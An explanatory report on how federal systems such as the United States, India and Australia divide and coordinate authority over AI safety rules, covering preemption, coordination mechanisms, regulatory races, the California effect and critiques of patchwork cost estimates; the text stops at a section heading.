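# How federations coordinate AI safety rules between national and state governments

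## Who can make AI rules in a federation, and how can governments share the task?

A federation is a country in which a national government and several state governments each make law directly for the same people. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), a constitution typically divides power between the two levels, and neither can change the division alone. In a unitary country, the national legislature can take back any power it has delegated. A confederation has a weaker central government, often with only the authority its members lend it. The United States, India, Australia, Brazil, Germany and Canada are federations. Below, "state" means any of their constituent governments, including provinces, Länder and territories.

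The constitutions of the United States, India and Australia do not mention artificial intelligence (AI), so a government that wants to regulate it must rely on existing powers, such as those over trade, crime or its own offices. Because national and state governments both hold such powers, both can regulate the same company, and their rules may conflict or duplicate each other. States may also weaken their rules to attract business. In the United States, most of the binding law in October 2026 came from the states. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes national AI governance as executive and voluntary, with binding rules found in state and sector-specific laws.

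### How constitutions divide power and settle conflicts

An exclusive power belongs to only one level of government, and a concurrent power belongs to both. Every federation also has to assign the residual power, which covers whatever the constitution does not list.

India's constitution lists which level of government can legislate on which subjects. Under Article 246, which India's Ministry of Education reproduces, only Parliament can legislate on subjects in the Union List (the Union is the national government). Only state legislatures can legislate on the State List, and both levels can legislate on the Concurrent List. Parliament also has the residual power, which covers subjects on none of the lists.

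In Australia and the United States, the states hold the general power to make laws. In the Parliamentary Education Office's *Australia's Constitution*, the Australian Government Solicitor explains that a state parliament can, with few exceptions, legislate on any subject relevant to that state, which is why criminal law, roads and education are mainly state matters. American states likewise have a general power to govern for health, safety and welfare, which lawyers call the "police power", though it covers much more than policing. Congress has no such general power and can legislate only under the powers listed in the constitution.

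Parliament would therefore probably have the power to pass a statute on AI in general in India, while the states would have it in the other two countries. But most AI rules govern a more specific subject, such as a sale, a crime or a hospital, so the dispute is over which listed power the rule really falls under.

When valid national and state laws conflict, the national one generally wins. Justia's *Article VI of the U.S. Constitution* gives the text of the Supremacy Clause, under which national laws made under the constitution are "the supreme Law of the Land" and bind the judges of every state. In Australia, section 109 makes a state law invalid to the extent of the inconsistency. The High Court of Australia held in the Engineers' Case of 1920 that this applies even when the state legislates under an exclusive power. In India, Article 254 gives priority to Parliament's law on a concurrent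 subject, although a conflicting state law can prevail inside that state if it has the President's assent. In all three countries, a national law overrides state law only if it is within the national legislature's powers.

American lawyers call the displacement of state law by national law preemption. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sets out, it can be express, when a statute contains words that displace state law, or implied. Courts find implied preemption in several situations:

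- national regulation is so pervasive that it fills a whole field;
- a company cannot obey both laws;
- the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

Congress can also write a savings clause, which protects certain kinds of state law. Courts look above all for Congress's purpose, so the same federal safety duty can either allow states to add their own rules or block those rules, depending on how Congress drafts it.

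Floor preemption sets a national minimum that displaces weaker state rules and leaves stronger ones in place. Legislators usually draft it as an express preemption clause plus a savings clause for stricter state requirements, according to Duke University's public policy school (Duke Sanford, 2022). ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the national ones, but not weaker ones. Ceiling preemption sets a national rule that states may not exceed. Suppose Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within 15 days. A state could still require reports within three days if the national rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A moratorium bans state rules for a set period, and it can apply even where no national rule replaces them.

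### Where power over AI lies in three federations

The table shows where six subjects that AI rules involve appear in the National Archives' *The Constitution of the United States*, India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Seventh Schedule* and the Parliament of Australia's *Part V*. If a text has no entry for a subject, the table lists the powers that governments use instead.

| Subject | United States | India | Australia |
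| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce | Congress: foreign and interstate trade (Art. I, § 8) | Union: interstate trade (List I, 42). States: trade within the state (List II, 26) | National: foreign and interstate trade (s 51(i)) |
| Communications | Congress: post offices and post roads (Art. I, § 8); otherwise the commerce power | Union: telephones, broadcasting and the like (List I, 31) | National: postal, telephonic and like services (s 51(v)) |
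| Corporations | No entry. States charter most companies; Congress uses the commerce power | Union: trading and multi-state corporations (List I, 43–44). States: most others (List II, 32) | National: foreign, trading and financial corporations (s 51(xx)) |
| Consumer protection | No entry. State police power; commerce power | No entry. Both: contracts and civil wrongs (List III, 7–8) | No entry. States' general power; national trade and corporations powers |
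| Policing and crime | Mainly states, under the police power | States: public order and police (List II, 1–2). Both: criminal law (List III, 1) | Mainly states; no general national entry |
| A government's own use | Each level for itself; for Congress, the "necessary and proper" clause (Art. I, § 8) | Union services (List I, 70). State services (List II, 41) | National: its departments (ss 51(xxxix), 52(ii)). States: their own |

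Congress has more power than the American column suggests, because courts read the commerce power broadly. It uses that power to regulate telephone networks and much of corporate life. Australia's corporations power is narrower than its wording suggests. *Section 51 (xx)* describes a 1990 High Court decision that the power does not extend to creating companies. Australia's national parliament can also use its external affairs power to carry out international agreements on subjects missing from its list. The Government Solicitor gives the example of blocking a state dam to honour an environmental agreement. A treaty on AI could plausibly widen national power in the same way.

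*Enumeration of Legislative Powers in India* (2023), a paper from the prime minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM), notes that each level of government in India has executive power over the same subjects as its legislative power. A state that legislates for its police can therefore also decide which AI tools the police use.

### What AI safety obligations require, and of whom

An AI safety obligation is a legal duty meant to reduce serious harm from AI. What it demands depends mostly on who bears it.

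Frontier developers' duties concern the models they train. In the American laws and bills, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained one or started to. The heaviest duties fall on developers above a revenue or spending threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine American and international texts, finds four duties in all of them. The developer must write a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe harms it guards against and how. It must also assess whether a particular model could cause those harms, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, reduce the risks it finds, and publish the framework, often with redactions. Most of the texts also require reports of serious incidents, and a few require an outside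 audit.

A deployer is a business or agency that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others, but didn't build the model. Examples include a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and a landlord who screens tenants with software. A deployer's duties apply to the use of the system. They can range from telling people that AI is involved, which Utah requires in regulated occupations, to assessing a system for bias before it affects anyone's job or housing. Colorado enacted the heavier kind of duty in 2024, but by October 2026 only disclosure requirements remained.

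Public agencies also deploy AI, and when a legislature regulates their use of it, it is instructing its own administration, through purchasing terms or limits on what police, schools and benefit offices may do. The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) counts about 250 bills on government use of AI across more than 40 US states in 2025. The risks also vary by level of government. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) associates state agencies' systems, which are most common in social policy and health care, with inequity and discrimination, and national agencies' systems with security and control over data.

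### Why the best level of government may differ

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) starts from a principle in economic theory that the most local government able to manage an issue should set the rules, provided it bears the full effects of its policy. Local rules work well where conditions vary and people gain more from rules suited to their area than companies lose from not having a uniform rule, while large economies of scale and scarce expertise favor central rules.

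Central rules seem to suit model development. The products resemble each other, much of the cost comes before the first customer, and serving one more state costs little. A state that regulates a frontier developer also burdens and protects people who cannot vote there. Central rules seem less suited to many uses of AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins list mortgage decisions and self-driving cars among the areas where states have traditional advantages and can usefully experiment. Each government also answers to its own voters for how its offices use AI. Even the White House framework of March 2026, which asked Congress to override state laws on AI development, would let states govern their own use of AI, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

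The boundary is still hard to draw. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Great American AI Act, a bill of June 2026, would preempt state regulation of model development for three years and leave the states their laws on deployment and use. But the company that trains a model often also sells the product built on it, and a duty to report incidents concerns both development and use, because most incidents happen in use.

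In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) doubts that anyone can settle such questions early. His example is airport noise, which is both an interstate matter and a local nuisance. Nobody could have sensibly allocated authority over it a few years after the airplane was invented, when modern airports did not exist. He also argues that the scope of any preemption should match the scope of the national policy that comes with it. On that view, the case for a national rule on frontier models does not justify preempting state law without replacing it. Fu and Phillips-Robins allow that a state may reasonably act first, even in a national market, if Congress is deadlocked.

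### Five ways to reach a common rule

1. Under national override, the national legislature enacts a rule and displaces state laws, with a floor or a ceiling. It needs no state's consent, but it works only where the constitution gives the national level power over the subject.
2. A joint decision body is a council in which national and state governments vote on common rules. On India's council for its goods and services tax (GST), under the constitution's article headed *Goods and Services Tax Council*, the national government has one-third of the weighted vote and a decision needs three-quarters, so it can block a proposal alone but cannot carry one.
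3. In agreed legislation, governments negotiate a text and then give it force through a model law (each state enacts it separately and can later amend it on its own), an applied law (the others adopt one government's statute by reference, so that amendments normally take effect everywhere) or, in Australia, a referral of powers (a state grants the national parliament power to legislate on a subject). A referral reaches only as far as its terms: Victoria's on industrial relations, as *The Corporations Power and Federalism* (2006) notes, left out people working under a contract for services.
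4. In voluntary imitation, one state copies another's law without any binding agreement, as New York did when it moved its frontier AI law towards California's. Each legislature remains free to change its copy, or to stop copying.
5. With conditions on funding, the national government offers states money if they adopt a rule or give one up, and so gains influence over subjects on which it may have no power to legislate. Australia's has shaped universities this way, while in the United States a 2025 proposal to tie broadband money to a pause on state AI laws ended when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

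Governments can combine these methods. India's GST Council, for example, recommends model laws as well as tax rates. American states that wanted a firmer commitment than copying each other's laws could sign an interstate compact, a binding agreement between them. The Constitution's text requires Congress's consent, but the Supreme Court has exempted compacts that do not encroach on national power.

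### Two failures and four tests

A shared rule is meant to prevent two failures. In a race to the bottom, states weaken their rules to attract business from one another, until all have weaker rules than they want. How often this happens is disputed. In a regulatory patchwork, a company must follow different rules in different states at once. A national floor stops the race but still lets stricter states adopt differing rules. A national ceiling ends those differences, but if the national legislature sets it low, every state is left with the kind of weak rule the race would have produced.

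The first test of a mechanism is therefore whether it prevents any state from dropping below the common minimum on its own. Floor preemption does this by design, but a model law does not, because each state can amend its own version.

An arrangement for sharing the task should also limit needless differences between rules. Some differences suit local conditions, and some are useful experiments. Different deadlines for reporting the same incident are harder to defend. CSIS reports that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Still, a little variation can be tolerable. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that carmakers adapted to two emissions standards, California's and the national one, but not to more.

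A mechanism must also adapt quickly. A threshold of 10^26 operations will be outdated if smaller, more efficient models become just as dangerous, and how quickly it can be changed depends on how many governments have to agree. The European Union's AI Office can act alone to designate a model below the EU threshold as a systemic risk. An abandoned California draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature and wait for a new statute.

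The government that writes a rule need not be the one that enforces it. When Congress overrode state food-labelling laws, it let the states enforce the national rules but not change them. In Germany, the national government generally enacts framework legislation and the states implement it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *what is federalism*. This arrangement puts more officials to work on a rule than a national agency might have, but officials in different states may interpret it differently.

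## Do states weaken their rules to attract business?

A race to the bottom can happen even if every government serves its own residents well. A simple game shows how this happens and how rewording a rule can prevent it.

### The race as a two-state game

Suppose two states each choose either a strict or a lax AI safety rule that applies only to developers located in that state. Each state values protection from harm and the jobs and taxes that developers bring. Using illustrative numbers, if both are strict, each gets a payoff of 4. If both are lax, each gets 2, because both have given up protection and neither has gained a company from the other. If only one is lax, it draws developers away from its neighbor and gets 5, while the strict neighbor gets 1.

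If the other state has strict rules, a state gets 5 from lax rules and 4 from strict ones. If the other state has lax rules, it gets 2 from lax rules and 1 from strict ones. Each state does better with lax rules in both cases, so both choose them and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) describes the supposed race in the same terms before arguing against it.

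If the obligation instead applies to every developer that sells in the state, wherever it is located, a developer gains nothing by moving, since it owes the same duties to reach the same customers. The strict state therefore loses no developers to the lax one. We can assign each state a payoff of 3 when their choices differ. The strict state protects its residents from the models sold there, though not from every model sold in the lax state. The lax state gets some protection without imposing the obligation itself, because some developers sell the safer version everywhere.

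| State A chooses | State B chooses | A's payoff if the rule follows the developer's location | A's payoff if the rule follows sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | Strict | 4 | 4 |
| Strict | Lax | 1 | 3 |
| Lax | Strict | 5 | 3 |
| Lax | Lax | 2 | 2 |

Under the sales rule, each state does better with strict rules whatever the other does. Being strict yields 4 rather than 3 if the other state is strict, and 3 rather than 2 if it is lax. The states therefore need neither an agreement nor a national floor. This holds as long as being lax alone yields less than 4 and being strict alone yields more than 2.

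A small state may not meet the second condition. If developers would rather stop selling there than comply, being strict alone might give the state a payoff of only 1, even under a sales rule. Two small states could then both stay lax, each waiting for the other. But if one state is large enough that developers would comply rather than leave, it will choose strict rules on its own, and the small state then does better by following (a payoff of 4 rather than 3).

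### When competition between governments helps

Some economists think that competition makes governments better. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956), the classic source, argues that people reveal which public services they want by moving to the town whose taxes and services suit them. This works only under strong assumptions: people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from and need not live near a job, and one town's services don't affect another's residents.

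Tiebout thought the argument applied with less force to American states, and few people move between them. *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2013), a survey of the empirical research, puts the five-year migration rate between states at 8.9% in 2000 and finds that jobs are a much stronger motive for moving than public services. The theory also fits severe AI harms badly because they can cross state borders. For example, nobody can escape a cyberattack carried out with a model by moving to another state.

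In their 1988 article *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, Oates and Schwab applied the idea to investment. In their model, workers stay put, capital moves freely, and each state sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. More capital raises wages, so a state relaxes its pollution limit only as long as residents value the added wages more than the clean air they lose. States also tax capital no more than the cost of the services it uses, and the resulting pollution standards are the best for society as a whole.

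In the race argument's game, the lax state's payoff of 5 includes a windfall at its neighbor's expense. The model has no such windfall, because the last bit of capital a state attracts brings benefits that only just match the harm.

But this result depends on the model's assumptions, including that pollution doesn't cross borders. Revesz explains that if a state taxes capital above the cost of services, each new factory brings in extra revenue, so the state relaxes its standard too far. If it subsidizes a prestigious plant, it loses money on the plant and has a reason to set its standard too high. In theory, then, competition can make standards either too lax or too strict, and Revesz concludes that the theory gives no general case for national minimum standards.

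Revesz also argues that even if states do compete by weakening their rules, a national minimum in one area can shift the competition to another. Suppose one state has weak environmental rules and strong worker-safety rules, and another has the reverse. A national environmental minimum raises costs only in the first state, which may then weaken worker safety to keep its companies. To end the competition completely, the national government would have to take over every rule and tax. This objection limits what a national minimum can do, but it isn't decisive, because a country might reasonably prefer that its states compete through tax breaks than through rules against catastrophic harm. The legal scholar Peter Swire answered critiques of this kind by arguing that competition among states would probably fail in significant ways if Congress repealed its environmental minimums.

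American company law is probably the closest real case to the first game. The law of the state where a company registers governs relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever the company operates, so a company can switch to another state's law mostly by filing papers. Delaware has attracted a majority of the largest public companies. Registration fees averaged 17% of the state's tax revenue from 1966 to 2000, according to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014).

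In 1974 the law professor William Cary called the result a "race for the bottom". He argued that Delaware writes its law for managers and against shareholders because managers choose where to incorporate. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that a company under bad law would pay more for capital and its share price would fall, until a creditor or a hostile buyer replaced the managers. Romano largely agrees with Winter and reads the data as showing that competition has made shareholders better off. Other scholars doubt that states compete with Delaware. Romano answers that states compete defensively, by revising their own codes when local companies leave.

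The dispute isn't over. Kahan and Rock, in *The New Political Economy of Delaware Lawmaking*, describe "unprecedented" amendments in 2024 and 2025 that reversed several court decisions, protected certain deals by controlling shareholders and restricted access to company records. But even if Winter was right about Delaware, his argument doesn't apply to AI safety, because it depends on investors, who lose money under bad company law and can make the company pay for it. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no investment in the developer.

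### The California effect

Strict rules can also spread because companies want access to a large market, which the political scientist David Vogel named the "California effect". Perkins and Neumayer (2010) explain how this works in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* When a large market requires cleaner cars, foreign makers redesign theirs to keep selling there. It is then cheaper for them to build one version for all their markets. They may also lobby their own government for the same standard, since it would burden local rivals that have not yet paid for the technology. Germany pressed for stricter European emission rules in the 1980s partly because its carmakers already met American standards.

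The California effect requires a rule about products and a market too large for companies to give up. California has such a market. Its residents accounted for one in eight dollars spent by American consumers in 2020, according to WVTF's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022). In the same piece, Vogel says that companies which don't want to make a separate product for California "might as well just make them according to California's standards".

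Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked for a broader version of the effect within the United States, using what companies spent on pollution control in each state from 1977 to 1994. They found that California played at best a minor role, and its immediate neighbors did not seem to follow it.

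The two results are compatible. A state's car standard applies to any new car sold there, wherever it was built, but most of the rules that make factories spend money on pollution control apply only to factories in the state, so a plant in Nevada has no reason to meet California's. Frontier AI models are more like cars. A developer can switch features on and off by state, but it writes its safety framework and runs its tests for the model as a whole.

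### What studies of American states have found

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) name two conditions for a regulatory race. Companies must move in response to differences in regulation, and governments must set their rules to influence those moves. They review labor, environmental, corporate and financial regulation and conclude that these conditions are rarely both met. Politics within each state usually matters more than competition for business. When rules converge, the cause is more often imitation or deliberate harmonization than a race.

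Heavily polluting industries respond to environmental regulation. The Clean Air Act regulates industry more tightly in counties that miss national air standards. The economist Michael Greenstone compared those counties with others, using 1.75 million observations of factories from 1967 to 1987. Millimet reports Greenstone's estimate that the tightly regulated counties lost about 600,000 jobs relative to the rest between 1972 and 1987. Some of those jobs may have gone to other counties in the same state. In most industries, environmental costs are too small to decide where a company locates.

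In 2005 the political scientist David Konisky sent a survey to 1,459 senior managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. More than 60% of those who replied said other states' actions influenced their own state's. Almost 60% said concern about the effect on industry was fairly or very important in discouraging a stricter standard.

But states can influence each other without racing to the bottom. In a race, a state loosens its rules when its competitors are laxer but does not tighten them when they are stricter. Researchers call this an asymmetric response and have looked for it in both law and enforcement.

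In a 1998 survey of state air-pollution programs, 11 of the 38 states that responded had set an air-quality standard stricter than the national one for at least one of six major pollutants, and eight had stricter standards for new sources of pollution. Matthew Potoski, who used the survey to study state standards, saw "no evidence of a race to the bottom". That reading seems too strong to me, because no state could legally go below the national standards, so the survey could not have found one that did. The economist Wallace Oates thought the stricter state standards were minor exceptions, and that they were rare because the national standards were already so demanding.

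In a companion to their California study, Fredriksson and Millimet compared factories' spending on pollution control in each of 48 states with the amount expected from the state's mix of industries. Only states that started out less strict than their neighbors responded strongly to them, which suggests a race to the top. This measure reflects enforcement as well as law, because companies spend less on complying with rules that nobody enforces.

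Many states, however, have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than national law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) finds that economic competition between states helped to spread these laws.

*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) used counts of inspections and penalties to examine how states enforced national air, water and hazardous-waste law from 1985 to 2000. According to Millimet's summary, when neighboring states increased enforcement by 10%, a state increased its own by 5 to 15%. But states did not respond in the asymmetric way that a race to the bottom requires, according to the abstract reprinted by Good Authority, a political science site. In related work, Konisky found that states more vulnerable to economic competition were no more likely to engage in such a race.

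Neal Woods had already found the opposite in surface mining. In data on 23 states from 1987 to 1999, states adjusted their enforcement only when their neighbors' enforcement was laxer. Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of mining and air-pollution enforcement in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* and found robust evidence of this asymmetric pattern in both. The pattern in mining is stronger under Republican presidents.

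This newer study weakens the reassuring 2007 conclusion, at least for enforcement. A race to the bottom might appear in enforcement first because a legislature has to vote in public to repeal a standard, while an agency can inspect less often without a vote. A national minimum for what state laws must say does nothing to stop this. An AI law could weaken in the same way if the responsible office never checked whether developers followed their published frameworks.

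Nearly all this evidence comes from the United States, which already had national environmental minimums, so it can't show what states would do without them. The best partial test is President Reagan's transfer of environmental authority to the states in the early 1980s. John List and Shelby Gerking found no sign that emissions of two major air pollutants worsened afterwards, but many of the national minimums stayed in place.

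### Have states weakened AI rules to compete?

Critics often warn that regulation will drive AI companies out of a state. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed broad duties on AI developers. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes a coalition letter that predicted a "chilling effect on AI research and development". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* warns that California could lose its competitive position if regulated companies relocate.

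These are predictions, some of them from opponents of the bills, and they aren't evidence that anyone has moved. The threat to leave is also weaker than it sounds, because the definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the company has its headquarters. A developer that moved to Texas but kept selling in California would probably still owe California the same duties. To escape them, it would also have to stop selling in California.

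California was the first state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If states were racing to the bottom, it should have been among the last to regulate frontier developers, because it has more jobs and tax revenue to lose. It is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes California's influence over AI policy to the presence of many of the largest AI companies in the state. Being a company's home state also makes it easier to investigate the company and enforce the law against it.

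Some critics of state regulation worry that one state's strict rules will spread beyond its borders. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* cites this "California Effect" as a reason for Congress to preempt most state regulation of advanced computing. This worry is hard to reconcile with the warnings about relocation, because a developer gains little by leaving California if California's rules bind developers everywhere.

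Companies may also prefer familiar rules to weak ones. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that states tend to converge on mainstream regulation, partly because corporations ask for rules they already know and partly because such rules are less likely to provoke national intervention.

A company's threat to go elsewhere is more credible when it plans a data center, because it can choose among many states before it builds, though it can't move the building afterwards. Rules on a data center's noise, water or power supply apply to the site, so a state can compete for the data center by weakening them. This doesn't work for duties on the model, because a company that trains in Ohio and sells in California must follow California's rules anyway.

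A company could still link investment to AI rules by offering a data center only to a state that drops its AI bill. That would bring back the payoffs of the first game, because the lax state would win the investment. The threat would be most credible where several states offer similar land and power. But Oates and Schwab's model implies that a state has no fiscal reason to loosen its rules for another data center if it gives away more in tax breaks than it earns from them. States can also compete through tax breaks, as Brazil's states did in their "tax war".

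Two retreats could look like a race. California ended up with a narrower law than the one Newsom vetoed, and Colorado cut its 2024 law back to disclosure requirements. Neither retreat by itself shows that a state weakened a rule to compete. That would take evidence that officials expected to win or keep business that would otherwise go to another state. Other causes can produce the same result:

- Lobbying can weaken a rule even if the company has nowhere else to go, and it would work the same way in a country with only one government.
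- Pressure from the national government can make a state give way even if no other state stands to gain. CSIS writes that the US government "has actively opposed attempts by U.S. states to regulate frontier AI".
- A state may choose a weak rule because most of the harm would fall on people elsewhere. Revesz treats this as a separate problem from the race, since it can arise even when no company moves.

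The remedy depends on why states weaken their rules. A national minimum standard stops states from competing to write weaker laws, but it does less to counter lobbying, because the same companies can ask Congress to set the minimum low.

A national rule can help a great deal when the problem is harm to people outside the state. Millimet describes a simulation of air pollution from American power plants by Spencer Banzhaf and Andrew Chupp. When each state considered only its own interest, total welfare was 31.5% lower than under the best possible policy. Under a uniform national policy, it was only 0.2% lower, even though that policy ignored every difference between the states. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but severe harms from a frontier model would also fall mostly outside the state that regulates it. The hardest case is when the national government itself presses states to weaken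 their rules, because they would then need a national minimum standard from the same government that opposes those rules.

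## What does a patchwork of state rules cost?

If states keep strict rules of their own, a company that sells nationwide has to follow many of them at once. The cost depends more on how the laws differ than on how many there are.

### When state laws overlap and when they collide

If two states impose identical duties on frontier developers and accept the same documents, the second law adds almost no cost, because one safety framework satisfies both laws.

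If states impose the same duties but each requires its own form, filing portal and signature, a developer does the safety work once but repeats the paperwork for each state. Each state adds only a small cost, but the total grows as more states adopt rules.

One state may also set a stricter duty that the company can adopt everywhere. A developer that reports every serious incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's usual 15-day deadline. The strictest state then sets the company's rule for the whole country, which is known as the California effect. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complain that national businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". They object to how strict the rule is and who chose it, but the company still has only one rule to follow.

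Contradictory duties make compliance impossible. If one state required developers to publish the full results of their biological-weapons tests and another made publishing them a crime, a developer subject to both laws would have to break one of them or leave one of the states, however much it spent. A company that spends enough can obey every law when the duties are identical, duplicated or merely stricter.

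A company can resolve many apparent conflicts between state rules by treating users differently by state. If one state ordered chatbot companies to keep teenagers' conversations for a year and another ordered them to delete the conversations after a month, a company could follow each rule for the users in that state. Rules truly conflict only when they govern something the company can't vary by state, such as how it trains a model or what it posts on the internet.

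States have had more time to pass privacy laws than AI laws, and their privacy laws mostly overlap. *The State of Privacy* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, compares 21 of them. Nineteen use the same definition of personal data, and all 21 let people see, move and delete their data. Only Iowa and Utah don't give people the right to correct their data, but a company can let everyone do so without breaking either state's law. ITIF still calls the patchwork "unworkable in the long term" because the laws differ in scope, enforcement and what they count as sensitive data.

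### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a common compliance program costs $2 million a year for staff, testing and documents, and that each state's variation adds $0.2 million for separate filings and legal review. Complying with three similar laws would then cost $2.6 million a year. If the laws differed so much that each needed its own program, the cost would be $6 million. With 50 states, the totals would be $12 million for similar laws and $100 million for separate programs.

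| Laws the company must follow | Annual cost | Share of revenue: developer earning $10 billion | Share of revenue: deployer earning $20 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One national law with the same duties | $2.0 million | 0.02% | 10% |
| Three similar state laws | $2.6 million | 0.026% | 13% |
| Three state laws needing separate programs | $6.0 million | 0.06% | 30% |

Any of these sums would be trivial for the large developer, but $6 million could ruin the deployer. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) makes the same point about startups, which lack the compliance departments of large technology companies.

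But if the three laws are similar, most of the deployer's costs come from the duties themselves. Replacing the three laws with one equally demanding national law would save it $0.6 million, and it would still pay $2 million. An exemption for small companies would save it more. The example also includes the cost of a program that the deployer would probably never need, because the heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers. A deployer that works in one state only has to follow that state's rules.

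### The trillion-dollar estimate for privacy laws

The best-known estimate of a patchwork's cost comes from Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, another ITIF report. They projected that 50 state privacy laws would cost businesses outside the state that passed each law $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. ITIF wants Congress to preempt these laws, and its *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among its donors.

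The calculation has five steps:

1. Count the privacy restrictions that each state passed from 2003 to 2021.
2. Add every other state's restrictions, weighted by that state's share of the national consumer-products, consumer-finance and advertising industries.
3. Multiply the result by a measure of how much each industry spends on software per worker.
4. Compare this index with industry earnings. One more restriction went with a 0.39% fall in earnings.
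5. Project the losses forward, assuming that 32 states have privacy laws by year 5 and all 50 by year 15, each with ten, four or two restrictions.

The trillion dollars is an estimate of what other states' restrictions cost, including the parts a national law might keep. These steps don't measure how the laws differ, so fifty identical laws would produce the same total as fifty different ones with the same number of restrictions.

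Castro and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't separate duplicated legal work from the other components of the loss. They controlled for year, industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states, which could also explain lower earnings. They estimated small businesses' losses at $20 billion to $23 billion a year by assuming that their share of losses matches their share of payroll. The forecast also seems to overestimate how quickly states pass privacy laws. ITIF's own count had reached only 21 broad privacy laws by June 2026, well short of the 32 expected by year 5.

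ITIF's study did not model a single federal law, although its press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022), compares the patchwork with "a single federal law". Later that year, ITIF's *Enacting a “Light-Touch” US Data Privacy Law Instead of Copying Europe* (2022) estimated the cost of a strict national law at more than $122 billion a year, and the saving from a lighter one at $116 billion. By ITIF's figures, one strict national law could cost more than the total out-of-state burden of 50 state laws. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that a law's requirements affect costs at least as much as the number of legislatures that pass one.

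### Estimates for AI laws

Crenshaw and Richards warn that the AI patchwork could leave the United States with up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less output by 2030. They took the 1% fall in productivity that the Common Sense Institute (2025) projected for Colorado under its 2024 law and applied it to the whole country. Their scenario gives every state the same law, so it doesn't measure the effect of differences between state rules, and a national statute with Colorado's duties would produce the same losses. The Colorado study also mostly leaves out effects on consumers, and the state has since repealed the duties whose effects the study estimated.

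They also cite a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business under California's new privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules, and give the example of a local coffee shop that hesitates to use AI as it expands across state lines. But the algorithm rule stems from a privacy law that would cover few coffee shops. Castro and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the law covered only businesses that had more than $25 million in revenue, held data on more than 50,000 Californians, or earned most of their revenue from selling data.

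The largest figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035. Cheaper government contracts would account for $39 billion, assuming uniform rules raise contractors' use of AI by 20%. The other $561 billion is tax revenue. To calculate it, CCIA used a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. It then multiplied the added output by 17.3%, the usual share of GDP collected in federal taxes.

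This estimate attributes all the growth that Penn Wharton expects from AI to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws stood. In its text, CCIA claims only that adoption would slow. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the growth, the tax gain would be about $56 billion. CCIA also warns of conflicting state rules but does not name two laws that a company cannot obey together. A year later, Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, wrote that inconsistent laws "can increase compliance costs" but gave no figure.

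Other estimates also measure the cost of strict rules without isolating the cost of differences between states. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, projects that strict AI rules, whether Florida's or other states', could cost Florida $38 billion a year. The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded finding that compliance makes up about 17% of the cost of building a regulated AI system.

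To measure the cost of differing state rules, researchers would need companies' compliance budgets from before and after a state passed a law much like one already in force elsewhere. Until someone collects those figures, a large estimate of the cost is mostly an argument for lighter rules, which Congress could adopt or reject whether or not it preempts the states. Critics see the cost argument as a lobbying strategy. *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025), from the racial justice group Color of Change, describes lobbyists who use the burden of differing laws to win "weaker but consistent" ones.

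### Why bill counts overstate the burden

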